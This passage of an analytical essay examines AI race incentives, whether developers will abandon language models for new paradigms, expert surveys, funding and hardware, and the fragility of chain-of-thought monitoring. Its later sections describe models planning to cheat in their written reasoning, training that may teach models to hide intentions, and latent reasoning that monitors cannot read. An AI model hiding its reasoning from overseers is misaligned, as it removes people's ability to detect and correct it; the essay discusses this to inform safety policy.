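A rival could also turn the predictor into an unsafe agent. Anyone with the model could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then take that action without asking whether it would cause harm. Bengio's method for building safe agents doesn't prevent this. He acknowledges that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, which is why he thinks international agreements are needed as well as technical safety.

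### The prize for arriving first

A lower safety tax gives developers less to gain from carelessness, but they still benefit just as much from being early. If every company could build perfectly safe AI at no extra cost, the first to automate research or win the largest customers would still be ahead, and two governments would each still want the stronger army. In Gan's model of the race, competing developers even speed up when safety research improves.

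Safer AI could even make winning the race more valuable. A government has a reason not to build a powerful system it expects to lose control of, but a system it expects to obey would be a dependable weapon. Bengio now thinks a dictatorship that uses AI to hold power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes there is a way to prevent the latter. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety is Δ/(ke), where Δ is its lead, k is how much progress it gives up for each unit of safety, and e is how much each side fears the other's success. If a new design halved k but doubled e, the leader would be no safer with the same lead.

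Bengio's proposed treaty therefore goes beyond safe design. Countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and to share its benefits. A cheaper safe design would make the first promise easier to keep. The other two would reduce what a country gains by winning the race, but a country that fell behind would have to trust the winner to honour them.

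## Whether competing developers would switch paradigms

A safer design such as Scientist AI can ease the race only if developers use it, and the leading ones have built their businesses on large language models. They have changed methods before, when they moved to reasoning models, but that change let them keep their data centres, software and existing language models. They would be slower to adopt a design that made those assets worthless.

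### What researchers expect

In a survey published in March 2025, 76 percent of the AI researchers who answered thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, The Decoder reported. Fortune took the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models.

The survey came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67 percent from academics and 19 percent from company researchers. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered those on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered the AGI questions, and the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 of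 them.

The question also covered all current approaches, not only language models, and didn't define what counts as scaling them up. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from shifts to another. Evolutions include better working memory and the ability to keep learning after release, which many researchers are already trying to add to frontier models. A completely new network design or training procedure would be a shift. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are insufficient for AGI, but think developers may reach it mostly by adding components. The 76 percent could therefore be right even if the paradigm never shifts.

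Researchers were more divided in a newer survey, which the news site Cybernews conducted in the first nine days of October 2026. Of the 103 researchers questioned, 52 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26 percent said current methods might be enough and 19 percent said they are enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the drop from 76 percent in the earlier survey to 52 percent isn't evidence of a trend. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

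In the same survey, 66 percent said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Together with the 52 percent who said a breakthrough is needed, that makes 118 percent, so at least 18 percent must hold both views. These respondents don't think that needing a breakthrough means a long wait.

Surveys of experts have a poor record in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as its expert panel's median date for AGI, decades later than most of the Cybernews respondents expect. The gap is partly due to the surveys' different definitions of AGI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that experts had underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. Genewein and colleagues report that by late 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds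 of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, and had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet created in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for AI, show how a sceptic of scaling can be partly right. Mike Knoop, who co-founded a prize for solving them, said that scale was not enough and that the winning idea would probably come from an outsider. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* reports his view and suggests that the big laboratories were pursuing new ideas "more as a side quest than a main quest". In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 made the first large advance on the puzzles, and by 2026 the best models solved about 98 percent of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, has since released harder versions. The best score on the newest version,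 under standard test conditions, rose from below 1 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September.

Knoop was right that the puzzles needed more than scale, since o3 relied on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. But a leading company came up with the idea and built it on a language model. These results don't prove that the current paradigm will reach AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that optimists and sceptics both expect scores to keep rising, but disagree about whether the gains will carry over to truly new kinds of task.

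### Alexander's argument from the age of paradigms

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that AGI could arrive soon even if it does need a new paradigm. Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, something that is a years old has a chance of

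a/(a + t)

of lasting at least another t years. The chance that it ends within t years reaches 25 percent when t is a third of a, and 50 percent when t equals a. The table applies this to several of the advances on Alexander's list. He gives the 25 and 50 percent figures for deep learning and the transformer, and the rest follow from the formula.

| The next advance has to be as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
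|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Long written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer or deep learning should therefore give that advance a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years. Alexander doesn't expect a long delay after the advance. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of them building up compute, which they now have.

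The answer depends heavily on which row of the table applies. LeCun rejects language models but not deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. The calculation also assumes that the next big advance will be the one required for AGI. If only half of such advances would be enough, the 25 percent figure falls to roughly 13 percent.

Lindy's Law also doesn't account for how long earlier advances took. Alexander's list shows a gap of 43 years between networks with several layers and modern deep learning. If advances of that size came at random, once every 43 years on average, the chance of one within five years would be 11 percent. Alexander replies that there are now far more AI researchers and that AI systems will soon help them, so he expects faster progress than his rule predicts. But having more researchers will lead to a new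 paradigm sooner only if some of them are looking for one.

His case against complacency survives most of this, because even an 11 percent chance within five years would be worth preparing for. His account of what companies will do is less convincing. He thinks frontier developers won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals "they already have lying around", then progress at the old rate. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when developers reach the limits of the current paradigm. But good proposals will be available then only if somebody develops them while language models still look like the better investment.

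### Why a leading developer waits

Gan's formula for how a lead affects a developer's chance of winning illustrates the incentive to switch, although the months in this example are invented. Three developers are level, so each has a 33 percent chance. One of them spends six months on a new method. If the method fails, the developer is six months behind and its chance drops to 24 percent. If the method works and puts the developer a year ahead, that chance rises to 55 percent. Trying the method is worthwhile if it has at least a 30 percent chance of working.

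If rivals copy the method so quickly that the developer ends up only three months ahead, success raises its chance to 39 percent, and the method needs a 64 percent chance of working to be worth trying. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that rivals do copy quickly, in which case each developer would rather let another take the risk. A developer that is already a year behind has a little less to lose, so for the same gain of a year it should try a method with a 25 percent chance of working.

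Chollet thinks this kind of concentration has already slowed progress towards AGI. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set it back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He blamed the end of open publication at the frontier and the rush of money and people into language models. The advances since then make his figure look too high, but nobody can know what other approaches would have achieved with the same resources. GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, predicts in *Alternative AI* that the alternatives will become "intellectual backwaters" if scaling continues to work.

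Large developers can pursue several methods at once, though. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that the company puts about half its effort into scaling and the rest into other work, according to *AGI, ASI, A*I* on John D. Cook's blog. Developers can also change a great deal without abandoning their current systems. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, increasingly reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, now use at least as much compute as the original training on text. A company can make such changes one at a time, measure the results and reverse any that disappoint.

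Frequent releases also favour some methods over others. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that a model that keeps learning after release would make little commercial sense while companies replace their models every couple of months, because each customer would need its own copy and would have to teach it again after every upgrade. Another reader thought that the lack of continual learning was the main thing holding AI back, and that a general system that had it could soon become superintelligent. If both are right, competition is delaying a powerful paradigm for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company that gets around the upgrade problem could suddenly be far ahead.

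### How much money goes to other approaches

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, according to a Tom's Hardware count from the spring. The best-known groups working on alternative paradigms have far less money.

| Group | Approach | Money raised or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever | Mostly secret | About $3 billion by April 2025 |
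| AMI Labs, founded by LeCun after he left Meta | World models, which learn to predict how an environment changes | About $1 billion in March 2026 |
| LawZero | Scientist AI | C$300 million from Canada and Germany |

The total is about 0.6 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in a single year. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since much of the $725 billion pays for serving customers, and the large companies also study other methods themselves. Sutskever made a similar point about his own company in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that rivals use much of their compute to run products and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks.

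Inventing a method can be cheap, as it was with the transformer, but showing that it still works at the size of a frontier model is expensive. Several billion dollars can pay for many new ideas but only a few full-scale attempts. Customers and investors are unlikely to abandon language models before they see a new method work at that scale.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the sceptics' case as largely a hunch. A hunch can justify funding a small company, but it is a poor reason for a leading developer to give up a measurable advantage.

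These groups all hope to avoid some commercial pressure. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding in 2024 that its business model would protect its research from short-term commercial demands. Bengio made LawZero a nonprofit for much the same reason. AMI Labs' investors expect a return, but the company told them to plan for years of basic research before large revenues.

Safe Superintelligence has still faced pressure from competitors. In 2025, Meta tried to buy the company and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, CNBC reported. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever still saw advantages in staying out of the market until the technology was ready, but he had become more sympathetic to releasing AI gradually so people could see what it can do. LawZero is the most protected from investor pressure, but it depends on governments that may want to build a national AI industry as well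 as make AI safe.

### How hardware selects a paradigm

A paradigm can also win because it suits the available hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had its central ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled one step after another and were too slow for large networks. Deep learning, which most of the field had neglected, became practical when researchers began to run neural networks on chips designed for video games, which could do many simple calculations at once.

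AI researchers had neglected neural networks for decades. Transformer recounts that Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but that by 1971 most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. One of Alexander's readers recalls leaving a doctoral programme in AI as late as 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad. This history is a reason to distrust majorities of experts, including the 76 percent who doubted current approaches in 2025, and not to assume that a neglected approach is bad.

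Hooker warned that specialised chips make the next change of paradigm harder. Companies now design chips for the calculations that today's networks need, so an idea that needs different calculations runs slowly and looks worse than it is. She estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. A large company can easily afford that, but it would be a large part of the budget for a group like LawZero. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with other reactor designs once light-water reactors had a head start.

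Alexander's prediction of a quick switch therefore holds better for some paradigms than for others. World models are usually deep networks, which existing data centres can train. Genewein and colleagues also mention networks that communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do, and analogue computers, which calculate with continuous physical quantities. Developers might need new chips to get the full benefit of either. Rivals and governments would then have several years' warning, and the present leaders would lose part of the advantage their data centres give them.

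### Whether AI will keep reasoning in words

Competition can also decide which paradigm survives, and the result may be less safe. People or other AI systems can read the steps that today's reasoning models write out, and sometimes notice that a model is planning to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a valuable but fragile opportunity. It exists because language models happen to work better when they think in text, not because developers designed it as a safety measure.

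More efficient methods may not keep a model's reasoning readable. Each word or part of a word that a model writes comes from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, so it can carry about 17 bits of information. The model's internal state at each step might be 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Researchers have built experimental models that feed this state directly into the next step instead of turning it into a word. Most of those bits may be useless, but if even a small fraction helps, such a model could think faster, and people could not simply read its reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also make written reasoning less readable if it rewards only the final answer. If developers instead reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to hide its intentions.

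In 2026, frontier models generally still wrote out their reasoning, and developers used it to monitor the models, although several companies showed customers only a summary. No common rule required developers to keep the reasoning readable. Some improvements that Genewein and colleagues expect, such as networks that carry information from step to step in an internal memory, could gradually make the written reasoning less complete.

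Readable reasoning also has commercial value, because it helps engineers find out why a model failed. Many companies might therefore keep it if hidden reasoning were only slightly better, but the leading companies have been so closely matched that even a small difference could matter. Once one of them gained a clear advantage from hidden reasoning, the others would have a strong reason to follow, even if they all preferred readable models.

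Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before adopting a new design. That would at least let rivals notice a change early. An outside evaluator could check the measurements, but the METR staff inside Anthropic may not see the architecture of its models. They could tell if the written reasoning disappeared, but it would be harder to tell if a model still wrote plausible text while doing the important reasoning elsewhere.

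### Who could influence the choice

Researchers' wishes may have little effect on whether developers switch paradigms. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, while the companies that employ many of the field's best people keep expanding. People other than researchers have more power to change what developers gain from each method.

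Public funders can pay for work that no company would risk, as the US Navy did for light-water reactors. They can do the most before a method has commercial backing, when a few hundred million dollars still makes a difference. A government could also lend a promising group enough compute for a full-scale test, which private investors may be unwilling to fund. If the test failed, companies would still learn which approach to avoid.

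Large buyers, such as armies, banks and health services, could insist on AI whose reasoning they can inspect, or on a guardrail like the one LawZero is building. This would reward safer designs without banning others. But it would affect only the systems companies sell. A developer could sell banks a model they can inspect and use an opaque one for its own research, where the greatest danger may arise.

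Regulation can cover internal systems too. Regulators would do better to require a property, such as reasoning that inspectors can read, than to prescribe a method that may soon be out of date. They can also influence the choice of paradigm unintentionally, since a limit on training compute makes efficient methods more valuable, including those hardest to inspect. Genewein and colleagues warn that economic pressure and international competition may override a deliberate slowdown. The same pressures could weaken a rule that kept a country's developers from using a faster method.

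Developers could agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable, for example at the meetings on safety standards that they promised in the White House Accord. No developer would have to give up an advantage if they agreed now, while the leading models still reason mostly in words. If Alexander is right that companies will choose a successor to language models within a few months of reaching a limit, a safer design will also have to be ready by then, with results from a large model showing that it works.
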